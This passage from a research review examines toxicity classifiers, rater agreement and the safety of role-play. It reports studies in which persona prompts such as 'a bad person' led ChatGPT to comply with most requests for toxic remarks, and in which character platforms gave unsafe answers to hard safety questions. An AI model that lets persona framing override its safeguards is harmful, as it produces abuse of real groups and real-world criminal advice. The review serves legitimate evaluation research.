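corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln[p / (1 − p)].

For Llama-3.1-8B the best T was about 9, which turns a confidence of 99 percent into roughly 62 percent. The correction cut calibration error to between a third and a sixth of what it was, but it can't change a verdict, because a probability above one half stays above one half. An operator who wants fewer false alarms on fiction would have to change the threshold, the instructions or the model. Hu also fitted T on data that was half harmful, so the corrected probabilities would still be too high for a library in which most novels are harmless, much as Perspective's were.

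These are mostly small open models, and none of the seven benchmarks was designed to test fiction. The results show how much two moderators' errors can differ on the same text, but not how either performs on fiction.

### How to test the fictional frame itself

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given judges the same passages and varied only whether the judges thought they were fiction. The studies of parent comments are a poor substitute. A parent comment shows what a reply responds to, but both people are normally speaking for themselves, and the person insulted is real whether or not the rater sees the parent. In a role-play, the parent is also written in character, and if it contains an insult, a classifier that reads both lines simply receives more abusive words.

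Other kinds of context carry more information than a parent comment. A genre label such as "stage thriller" applies to every line and suggests that a threat is part of a performance. A character sheet identifies the speaker and can limit what the character may say. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models keep to assigned roles, includes a villain whose targets must stay inside the story and whose rhetoric must not mirror real-world hatred. With that sheet, a moderator could treat a threat to an imaginary innkeeper differently from a speech that uses the language of real bigots. A whole plot can also show whether readers are meant to share the villain's contempt. The finding that a parent comment changes 5 percent of labels is therefore weak evidence of how many labels a fictional frame would change.

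The natural experiment is a set of minimal pairs, meaning two versions of an item that differ in one respect. Take the lines "I know where you sleep. By Friday you'll be in the ground." One version introduces them as a smuggler's words to a rival in a play, and the other as a message to a shopkeeper from a former business partner. For each passage i, the effect of the frame on a classifier's score s is

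dᵢ = s(passage i, fiction) − s(passage i, sincere).

An average d near zero would mean that the classifier's scores do not account for the frame. That would be a fault for the smuggler's threat, but not for a sketch that gives out a private citizen's real address, so the right size for d depends on the passage. Researchers would need separate groups of readers to rate the harm of each version, and could then compare the change in scores with the change in ratings. They could not rely on labels from existing benchmarks, because those labels sometimes fail to account for fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model, gives the example of a test that treats a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe.

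Researchers have already developed most of the methods needed to test whether a fictional frame changes a verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) had three language models judge the same 1,520 chatbot responses under four descriptions of what would follow from the verdict. Replacing those descriptions with genre labels would test the effect of presenting a text as fiction. Yue made minimal pairs by changing "you" to "they" and had models label both versions in one shuffled batch. Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, Haiku flagged 28.4 percent of the "you" versions and 19.5 percent of the "they" versions, so changing a pronoun alone can change a verdict. A test of the fictional frame would therefore have to keep the pronouns the same in both versions.

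Such an experiment would also have to control how the model is questioned. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97 to 33 percent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for reasons before a verdict could change the verdict as much as changing the story. The experiment should therefore pair each passage with several wordings of the question, with the answer options in both orders.

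The two introductions should be equally long, because extra words alone can change a score. This matters most for Perspective and Detoxify, because the introduction has to be part of the text they score. Many other tools have similar limits. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten moderation systems on real chatbot failures, and some could process a whole conversation while others could process only single messages.

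A version with no introduction is worth including, but it isn't neutral, because a judge may imagine a setting. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) had models describe the likely speaker and situation behind harmless comments that they had wrongly flagged. Asking for the same description of an isolated threat would show whether a model reads it as a real crime or a fictional scene.

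Models may also react too little to a short introduction. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models tested, which are now old, rated the two similarly. If a model ignores the word "play", testing it with a longer introduction, such as a full character sheet, would help show whether it missed the cue or disregards fiction altogether. The stated context can also be false, so a classifier should treat it as evidence rather than simply accept it.

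The experiment need not be very large. Suppose the frame changes 5 percent of yes-or-no labels, the same share that a parent comment changes, and 70 percent of those changes go in one direction. Researchers would need about 940 passages, yielding about 47 changed labels, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the direction. If the frame changed a quarter of the labels, fewer than 200 passages would be enough.

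## How human raters judge fictional text and fictional targets

Researchers usually test toxicity classifiers against labels from human raters. Several raters label each text, the majority label is treated as correct, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of those majority labels it reproduces. Human raters have a clear advantage with fiction because they know that a fictional innkeeper can't be hurt. But they answer only the question researchers ask, which is rarely about harm. Three raters may all find a pirate's curse offensive and still disagree about whether it could harm a reader.

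When a toxicity score differs from a human label, the classifier may be wrong, or the raters may hold different values, so that no single label is right. The raters may also have been asked about rudeness or suitability, in which case even a perfect match would reveal little about harm. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about values or change what the raters were asked.

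### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who answer "no" most of the time will often agree even if neither of them reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 story passages and each flag 20. They both flag the same 10 and both pass the same 70, so they agree on 80 percent. If each had flagged 20 passages at random, they would agree on about 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each had flagged 50 passages and they still agreed on 80 percent, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa depends on how often raters flag passages, so comparisons between studies are rough.

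Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all texts. With three raters, a passage scores 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because then only one of the three pairs agrees. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can also handle missing ratings and treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

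All three statistics measure reliability, not validity. Two raters told to flag every passage containing the word "blood" would reach a kappa near 1, even though their labels would not measure harm.

Raters also tend to agree less on how much damage a text could do than on what it is about. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, raters agreed closely on the kind of disability a prompt concerned (an alpha of 0.86), less on how harmful the prompt was (0.63), and less again on measures of severity (0.43 to 0.56). They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but one rater's typical score could be twice another's.

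When pairs of raters judged whether 525 model responses were harmful, they disagreed on 27 percent of them, with an average kappa of 0.31. The harm rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers resolve disputes. It would be about 13 percent if every disputed response counted as safe and 40 percent if every one counted as harmful. When an extra rater settled the disputes, it was 23.6 percent. Harm in a story is probably no easier to judge, because raters also have to decide whether the fictional context makes a response more or less harmful.

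### High scores on detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues (2021) provide the clearest evidence of plain classifier error. They compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of text from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, which continued sentence openings from the web. They tried to make the model's output less toxic by removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, rejecting outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and steering the model away from toxic wording during generation. Using Jigsaw's labels, 49 raters then judged whether each sampled continuation added to the toxicity of its opening, with at least three raters per sample.

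On average, Perspective scores and human ratings fell together, so the methods reduced toxicity and the scores reflected the improvement. But among samples scoring above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the high-scoring samples were false positives. For continuations of toxic openings in this range, the rank correlation between scores and ratings fell from 0.65 with the original model to 0.13 with the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

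This is partly because detoxification removes text that really is toxic, so false positives make up a larger share of the remaining text with high toxicity scores.

Perspective sometimes gave high toxicity scores to harmless text, including 0.90 for a description of a beer, 0.87 for remarks on truffle oil and 0.95 for an advertisement for music lessons. Five of the seven examples in one list contain words such as "spiciness" and "spiccato", which begin with the letters of an ethnic slur, and this may have raised the scores. Welbl and colleagues also found that continuations of tweets in African American English received higher automatic toxicity scores than continuations of other tweets, even after filtering, although human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

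These figures have limitations. The strongest combination of methods left only three samples in the top band, and the texts were fragments of web prose, not stories. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with an alpha of 0.48. They found the instructions unclear on several points that matter for fiction, including whether quoted abuse, satire, sexual content and neutral accounts of war should count as toxic. Whether a war story counts as a "false positive" could therefore depend on how the raters interpreted the instructions.

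The study collected one direct measure of harm, from the raters themselves. About 62 percent said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without negative language. But they were reading such text for hours as a job, which is very different from choosing to read a violent novel.

### Raters with different beliefs

A classifier that perfectly predicted the majority label would still reflect the majority's values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly raters' values relate to their ratings. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, then surveyed their attitudes.

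Scores on a scale of racist beliefs, with items such as denying that racial inequality exists, best predicted how racist participants rated posts that disparaged Black people. Participants who scored higher on the scale rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and differences on the scale account for about a third of the variation between people's average ratings. Participants who believed that hate speech harms its targets gave higher ratings (0.53), and those who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted gave lower ones (−0.47).

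Five other posts contained swearing but no slurs or attacks on any group. People with more traditional values found these more offensive, though the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Two of the five posts were about fictional characters and insulted no real person. In one, a fan of *Game of Thrones* hoped that Queen Cersei would suffer a crushing defeat, and in the other, someone wondered whether two characters were important enough to include. Sap and colleagues averaged the ratings of all five posts, so we can't tell from their results whether raters judged the posts about fictional characters more leniently. But a rater who dislikes swearing can find the post about Cersei offensive without thinking that it hurt anybody.

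In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post, and compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For posts that disparaged Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with ratings from people low on it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), so it only weakly suggests that the classifier reflected some people's views more than others'.

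Newer work suggests that a few well-chosen questionnaires won't explain most disagreement among raters. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful prompts to AI systems were. Raters' traits and the prompts' features together accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in those ratings. The rest presumably includes personal experience, mood and carelessness, which are hard to tell apart in a single rating.

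Disagreement between raters that comes from different values is meaningful and shouldn't be averaged away as noise. For example, a horror magazine and a primary school could each choose raters who suit their readers, ask them to label the same ghost story, and get opposite labels that are both right for their purposes.

### Disgust, offence and harm

People judge imagined wrongdoing more leniently than real wrongdoing, but how much more depends on the kind of wrong. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017) ran five experiments on this "fictive pass" in *Imagining wrong* and found that a fictional context softened condemnation of harmful acts more than condemnation of "impure" ones, meaning abnormal acts involving the body. Rottman and Young (2019), who cite this finding in passing, state starkly that people judge someone who imagines a harmful act in a fictional context as much less wrong than someone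 who commits one, but judge someone who imagines an impure act as nearly as bad as someone who performs it. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people treat the impure fantasy as a sign of bad character.

The experiments tested moral judgements of people, not labels for text, so applying them to annotation means assuming that raters judge text in the same way. If they do, they will forgive a fictional murder more readily than a fictional sexual act that disgusts them, even if neither story hurts a reader. This could matter a great deal for chatbot logs, where sexual content accounts for most flags on users' messages. A high rating for an erotic story might reflect the rater's judgement of the person who wanted to read it.

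When raters are asked about harm, disgust may still influence their answers. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined raters' comments on AI-generated images. Concern for purity, a value closely tied to disgust, was associated with higher harm ratings about as strongly as concern for other people was (coefficients of 0.85 and 0.79).

Some surveys combine harm and offense in a single question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another study of AI images, asked people how "harmful or offensive" they found each image, on a scale from 0 to 4. Women's ratings averaged 1.08 and men's 0.85. These ratings don't show whether women saw more danger in the images or liked them less.

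### Ratings of stories

Few studies have asked people to rate fiction passage by passage. One of the earliest, *Sex, drugs, and violence* (Raimondo and Rudzicz, 2016), used more than a thousand story excerpts from Wattpad, a site where members publish their own writing. The excerpts were typically about a thousand words long, and three crowd workers rated each one for sex, violence and substance abuse on a four-point scale from no inappropriate content to explicit or disturbing content.

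Agreement between raters (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.17 for violence, 0.13 for sexual content and 0.01 for substance abuse, the last of which is no better than chance. These values are low partly because kappa ignores the order of the scale, so "mild" against "mature" counts as much as "none" against "explicit". But correlations between raters, which do reflect the order, were also low, at less than 0.12 for substance abuse.

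These labels are too unstable to be a good basis for testing software. Raimondo and Rudzicz trained a model that found up to 96 percent of the sexual content in their test excerpts, but that version correctly cleared only 10 percent of the excerpts without it. The raters' question is also a problem. They judged whether a passage was suitable for children or a professional setting, but a love scene can be unsuitable for an office without harming the adult who chose to read it.

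Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, came much closer to asking about harm. They collected 4,135 five-sentence passages of fan fiction and had three people judge whether each needed a warning for one of eight subjects: violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny or ableism. Raters were told to imagine a reader who had a painful past experience of the subject and wanted to be warned about it. The instructions called for a warning if "a vulnerable reader is harmed by reading the text".

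The raters unanimously rejected a warning for 2,234 passages and unanimously supported one for 353. Another 935 passages got one vote for a warning and 613 got two. These counts are enough to work out Fleiss's kappa. Observed agreement is

(2,234 + 353 + 1,548 × 1/3) / 4,135 ≈ 0.750,

where 1,548 is the number of split passages. The raters cast 26 percent of their votes for a warning, so chance agreement is 0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.615, and

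κ ≈ (0.750 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.35.

This matches the overall alpha that Wiegmann and colleagues report. Much of the agreement comes from passages that clearly needed no warning. All three raters thought a warning was needed for only 19 percent of the 1,901 passages where at least one did.

Agreement between raters ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. The racism figure somewhat overstates how well raters agree, because many of those passages contained slurs, which are easy to recognise, and because the team replaced one rater whose answers systematically contradicted the other two. Replacing that rater is sensible if they were careless, but it would also remove someone with a sincere minority view.

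Personal sensitivity accounts for some of the disagreement. One rater wanted warnings on 9 percent of the violence passages, and the other two each wanted them on 25 percent. Fantasy and science fiction settings also tended to divide raters. A passage about a plague-ridden town whose mutated inhabitants turn to cannibalism got two votes for a death warning, while a graphic description of a character choking on blood got three. The strange setting may have made the first passage seem less threatening, but the second is also more vivid, so the setting may not explain the difference.

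Wiegmann and colleagues tested eleven classifiers on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, where guessing would be right half the time. Most averaged between 60 and 70 percent accuracy. The highest accuracy, 82 percent, came from a model whose training and test passages the team had found with the same keywords. When the keywords differed, its accuracy fell to 61 percent. Mixtral, an open language model that received only instructions and examples, reached up to 71 percent under those conditions. None of these models is current.

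The classifiers made most of their mistakes where the raters disagreed. Mixtral correctly classified only 30 percent of the passages with one vote for a warning, compared with at least 70 percent of the others. But the right answer for a one-vote passage depends on whether the researchers require one vote or a majority for a warning. The same verdict would be right under one rule and wrong under the other, so part of a classifier's apparent error is disagreement among the raters.

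The raters were computer science students, and none were clinically affected by the subjects they judged. Their votes reflect their guesses about what would harm a vulnerable reader, which may differ from what actually harms one.

### When fans insult a fictional character

In otome games, the player takes the role of a heroine and develops romances with characters controlled by the game. The genre has large and sometimes quarrelsome online communities. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 620,045 posts about these and other games from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. The posts are sincere remarks by real people, not fiction, but some are about fictional characters. The study can therefore test whether an insult needs a real target to count as toxic, but it can't show how raters would judge a villain's dialogue.

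Two of the researchers, who had both played otome games for more than six years, labelled 4,308 of the posts. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity and sorted toxic posts into eight target groups: players, non-player characters, game developers, platform moderators, policymakers, identity groups such as women, other people and companies connected with the games, and unknown. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 for toxicity and 0.82 for the target. When the team relabelled posts from 200 threads with the whole conversation visible, the new labels closely matched the old ones (kappa of 0.91), so missing context doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

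They compared three existing classifiers with four language models given special instructions for this task. The table leaves out the weakest language model and COLD, a classifier built for Chinese text.

| Detector | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Weibo F1 | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
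| DeepSeek-V3, instructed | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini, instructed | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o, instructed | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

On Reddit, three out of four of Perspective's flags were wrong and it missed most of the toxic posts, even though the researchers had chosen the thresholds that gave it the best F1 on those same posts. Its accuracy was 93 percent, but only 4.5 percent of the posts were toxic, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been more accurate. Instructions alone didn't guarantee success either, since GPT-4o missed 90 percent of the toxic Reddit posts with the same kind of prompt that worked for a smaller model in the same family.

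Zhang and colleagues had a firm rule that insults to characters, such as "a disgusting creep", were toxic. They allowed criticism of the writing, such as a complaint that a character's story was "written lazily". They accept that characters cannot be harmed, but they adopted the rule because many players feel strongly attached to these characters and rely on the communities for support. Such players may take an insult to a favourite character as hostility towards themselves, and the resulting quarrels can make the community less welcoming.

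This is plausible, and it fits Perspective's definition, which concerns people leaving a discussion. But the study didn't ask any players whether such posts upset them or drove them away. A closer reading of 50 toxic posts about characters found mostly disappointment with the story or with a character's design. The person with the strong attachment may sometimes be the one writing the insult. Zhang and colleagues call these posts only a potential risk to the community.

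The finding that Reddit's otome fans direct their hostility mainly at characters depends on the rule. The team labeled the full collection with the best detector for each platform. In Reddit's general otome community, characters were the target of 36 percent of toxic posts, developers of 23 percent and players of 10 percent. If insults to characters didn't count, the share of posts labeled toxic would fall from 3.7 to about 2.4 percent, and developers would be the most common target, at 36 percent of those posts.

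The rule alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to posts about *Genshin Impact*, an adventure game with a mixed audience, and developers remained the main target there. Otome players on Reddit do seem to insult characters unusually often. The rule also doesn't account for the gap between the platforms. About 22 percent of posts in Weibo's general otome community were toxic, and only around 6 percent of those targeted characters. Without the rule, Weibo's rate would be roughly nine times Reddit's instead of six.

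The comparison of detectors needs a similar check because the instructed models had an advantage. Their prompts included an insult to a love interest as an example of a toxic post, while Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint could not be told that such insults counted. About a third of the toxic Reddit posts in the labelled sample targeted characters. Even if both tools had missed all of these, Perspective would have caught only 59 percent of the rest (0.39/0.66) and OpenAI's endpoint 9 percent. On Weibo, where few insults targeted characters, the instructed DeepSeek model was still far ahead. Most of the older tools' failures are therefore real errors by the standard of the labels, and slang and disguised spellings probably caused many of them.

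Agreement was much higher on the otome labels (kappa 0.84) than on trigger warnings (0.35) because two experts worked out a detailed rule for the otome labels together and then followed it consistently. The students who rated fan fiction had to estimate how a passage would affect a stranger, which is a harder question but closer to the one that matters for fiction. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the otome labels are a better measure of harm.

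### Separating the sources of disagreement

Researchers could distinguish mistakes, values and badly chosen questions by asking each rater, for every passage, whether the wording is rude, whether reading it could hurt someone, and if so, who. Each rater would also see some passages again a week later.

If a classifier flags a description of a beer and every rater answers "no" to both questions, the classifier is wrong. If raters split over a torture scene, give the same answers a week later, and divide along lines that an attitude questionnaire predicts, they disagree because their values differ, and no amount of training will produce one correct label. If their answers change from week to week, the passage or the instructions are probably unclear. If nearly everyone finds an insult to a game character rude but thinks it hurts nobody, a classifier that flags it matches the usual label, but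 the flag isn't evidence of harm.

Allowing uncertain answers would also help, because yes-or-no labels hide doubt. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used four grades for prompts to AI systems, from safe to harmful with two uncertain grades between them. A question about becoming an apprentice in a role-playing game received the safer uncertain grade, and a request for a comedy sketch about refugees received the more harmful one.

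Finding the right raters is the hardest part. Survivors of abuse are best placed to judge whether a scene of abuse could hurt other survivors, but asking them to read hundreds of such scenes might cause the harm the study is meant to measure. Wiegmann and colleagues considered using survivors as raters but knew of no practical and ethical way to do it.

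## Toxicity tests of models playing characters

Researchers can also give a language model a character to play and measure how the toxicity of its output changes. This lets them control who is speaking, which they can't do with broadcast scripts or chat logs. But a higher score could mean either that the model is producing text that could hurt somebody or that it is playing an unpleasant character well. To tell these apart, researchers need a separate measure of role fidelity, which is how closely a model's words match its character's personality and conduct, and the first large test didn't include one.

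### ChatGPT with 90 personas

In March 2023, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues told GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to "speak exactly like" each of 90 personas (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023). The personas were 69 real people such as Muhammad Ali and Steve Jobs, 12 common names from six countries, and nine descriptions such as "a bad person".

The team then asked the personas for remarks on 123 subjects, mostly with prompts such as "Say something bad about" a country or a religion. They generated five answers for each pairing of persona and subject, scored them with Perspective and kept the highest score. In a second test, the personas completed 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows some of the averages and how often the model complied when asked for toxic remarks.

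| Persona | Toxicity of remarks | Complied with requests for toxic remarks | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

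The highest of these averages is nearly six times the score with no persona, in line with the "up to six times" that Deshpande and colleagues report. Because they kept the highest of five scores, the figures describe the worst answer a user might see in five attempts. If one answer in ten were abusive, about 41 percent of sets of five would contain at least one abusive answer.

Some of the rise is surely acting. Deshpande and colleagues told the model to copy a bad person's style and then asked it for something bad, so an abusive answer followed both instructions. Its scores also fell slightly when it played a good person. Faithful acting is a weaker explanation for the real people, though, because the researchers didn't compare the answers with anything those people had said. In one answer, the model playing Ali mocked a profession for scrolling through Instagram all day, although Ali retired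 from boxing almost three decades before Instagram existed.

The answers wouldn't be harmless even if the model played its characters well, because many of the targets were real. The subjects included 30 countries, ten races, five religions and five sexual orientations. In one answer, the model, playing "a nasty person", called the members of a race dirty and backward. Most of the characters were also real people, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that the answers could defame those people.

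Other subjects, such as oligarchy and singing, cannot be hurt. The averages combine them with the races and religions, so a sixfold rise in the score doesn't show a sixfold rise in harm.

### Later tests of personas

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in Chinese with four models: Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They translated the personas, dropped some they considered inappropriate in a Chinese context, and asked the models for remarks on 240 social groups. For each prompt and group, they divided the toxicity score with a persona by the score without one, then took the median of these ratios.

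The results varied widely. Qwen's median ratio was about 9.4 when it played a hateful person and was asked for something toxic. DeepSeek's exceeded 10 when it played "a nasty person", even with milder requests. Hunyuan refused far more often than the others, and its ratio mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie's ratio passed 40 when it played a dreadful person and was asked for something good about a group.

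The last figure looks alarming mainly because Ernie's score without a persona was close to zero, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Ernie's score rose fortyfold, from 0.01 to 0.40. ChatGPT's rose less than sixfold, from 0.11 to 0.64, but the absolute increase was larger. Ratios are a poor way to compare models whose starting scores differ this much.

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on RealToxicityPrompts, using personality traits instead of named characters. Low agreeableness raised toxicity by an average of 13.67 percent, and high agreeableness lowered it by 11.47 percent. The direction is the same as in 2023, but an irritable character seems to raise toxicity much less than "a terrible person" does.

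Newer releases have replaced all of these models, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. None of the three studies measured how faithfully the models played their characters alongside toxicity.

### Sixteen character platforms

Most people who talk to AI characters use ones that other users have published on platforms such as Character.AI and JanitorAI, rather than writing their own system prompts. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested 16 of the most popular platforms. On each, it tested the 100 most popular characters and another 100 chosen at random from the default listing.

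The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests in 16 categories, including toxic content, defamation, fraud and security threats. Wei and colleagues used 5,000 of its harder questions. On each platform, they divided the full set among the popular characters and again among the random characters, so that each character answered 50 questions. In total, 3,200 characters answered 160,000 questions.

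MD-Judge, a guard model that accompanies the benchmark, then rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Wei and colleagues counted 3 or above as unsafe. The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 percent of the questions on average, ranging from just under 39 percent on LoveScape to about 80 percent on Joyland. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, averaged 17.7 percent, and none reached 25 percent.

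The gap is too large to be a statistical accident, but its cause is less clear. The general models received the questions under default settings and played no characters. The platforms differ in at least two ways. Their models play characters, and many platforms fine-tune a model to stay in character and speak more freely. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

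Wei and colleagues compared characters by personality, occupation and relationship to the user, after subtracting each platform's average from its characters' scores. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters scored about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, and villains more than 15 points above. Humble, optimistic and diplomatic characters scored about 10 points below. If humble characters are spread fairly evenly across the platforms, they still gave unsafe answers to roughly 55 percent of the questions, three times the rate of the general models.

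So villainous personalities explain only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from the platforms' models, their general instructions, or playing a character at all. Researchers could separate these causes by asking Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o the same questions with and without the same 200 character profiles.

### Whether MD-Judge works on in-character answers

A guard model trained on ordinary chatbot answers might misjudge answers given in character, such as a pirate's. The appendix to the platform study at least partly addresses this. Wei and colleagues labelled a random sample of 500 questions and answers from their own experiments for safety. MD-Judge's labels matched theirs 85.2 percent of the time, with a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.884.

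These rates correspond to 276 answers that the researchers considered unsafe and 286 that MD-Judge flagged, with 42 false alarms and 32 misses. These errors nearly cancel out, so they probably didn't inflate the 65.1 percent by much.

However, MD-Judge wrongly flagged 42 of 224 safe answers, or 19 percent. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 17.7 percent of the general models' answers even if all of them had been safe. Its false alarms must therefore be less common on the general models' answers, many of which were plain refusals, and more common on some other kind. In-character answers are an obvious candidate, but the appendix doesn't give separate results for them.

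The researchers also labelled the answers for safety, not for harm to anyone, so agreement with their labels shows only that the judge applies roughly their standard. MD-Judge agreed with a newer guard model, Qwen3Guard, on 92.1 percent of all the answers, but this too shows only that the two models apply similar standards.

### What the 65 percent describes

Wei and colleagues asked each question in a new chat, with no story leading up to it. They chose this design because it makes a failure easy to attribute to one input, and because they consider a direct question closer to normal use than an elaborate jailbreak. They asked each question twice in a row and joined the two answers, since some platforms cut long replies short and some characters open with a fixed greeting. Every character therefore had two chances to produce something unsafe, though the general models were apparently tested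 the same way.

In this test, a character answers questions that come from outside the story. A user who asks a vampire for help with fraud in the first message hasn't set up a fictional scene, so advice that would work in real life is harder to excuse as part of one. But few users open a chat this way. The 65.1 percent rate of unsafe answers applies to difficult safety questions, and the share of unsafe replies in ordinary chats could be much lower.

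Single questions also can't reproduce the long conversations that preceded some reported injuries to users. Wei and colleagues suggest tests with several rounds of conversation as a next step.

Some platforms allow sexual content, so Wei and colleagues didn't count unsafe answers to adult-content questions when a character had permission to produce such material. This made little difference to the totals because it affected only one of 16 categories. Characters without that permission still gave unsafe answers to an average of 46 percent of the adult-content questions, which is a failure on platforms that promise to filter such material.

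The correction depends on the question's category, though, and the answer may fall into a different one. On most of the models and platforms, MD-Judge assigned 20 to 30 percent of unsafe answers to a different category from the question. So if an adult character answered a question about privacy with a seduction, the answer could still count as unsafe despite the correction.

Wei and colleagues apply the principle behind the correction only to sex. They accept that an adult scene isn't unsafe when the platform permits it and the character exists to provide it. The same could be true of a villain's threats on a horror platform, but Wei and colleagues count those as unsafe.

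Wei and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and they don't want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation. They are concerned about content that goes beyond what a user would expect from the character. For example, they argue that someone who chats with a criminal character may be prepared for toxic language, but that real advice on fraud from that character is more worrying.

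Their results by category suggest that this happens often. Questions about security threats, illegal activities and manipulation had the highest unsafe rates, with medians around 80 percent. But an unsafe rating doesn't show that the advice would work, since a pirate who only agrees to rob a bank could get a 4, the same as a character who lists workable steps.

Popular characters had higher unsafe rates than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if users preferred dramatic characters and the benchmark tended to rate drama as unsafe.

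### How well models play villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that models with higher toxicity scores play villains more faithfully. It tested models on 800 characters, mostly from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in the *Game of Thrones* books. Each model received a character profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

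Another language model then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and gave each a penalty from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a long scene.

In one of their examples, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 5 points for having her give away vital information for little in return and 3 for having her snarl with rage. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, played her as a subtle provocateur and lost 4 points for one reckless moment. Assuming Maeve spoke six times in each version, Claude's portrayal would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and GLM's would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

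Claude's scene was a shouting match full of open insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues didn't run a toxicity classifier on it, but it would almost certainly have scored higher for toxicity than GLM's quiet battle of wits, even though it was the worse performance. They found that models often replaced a villain's cunning with simple aggression.

Average fidelity across all models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The order was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the character, and letting models reason before answering didn't improve fidelity. Villain scores ranged from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6.

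The decline is consistent but modest. The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, and either a little over one extra penalty point or four fewer turns of dialogue would produce it. The comparison therefore also depends on villains and heroes speaking about equally often.

Older benchmarks would probably miss the problem. According to *RoleCDE* (2026), RoleBench, a standard test of role-playing, checks whether a model follows role instructions and stays consistent with a character's background, but doesn't require it to decide between conflicting values. A model could do well on RoleBench and still play every scheming character as a thug.

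### Does safety training weaken villains?

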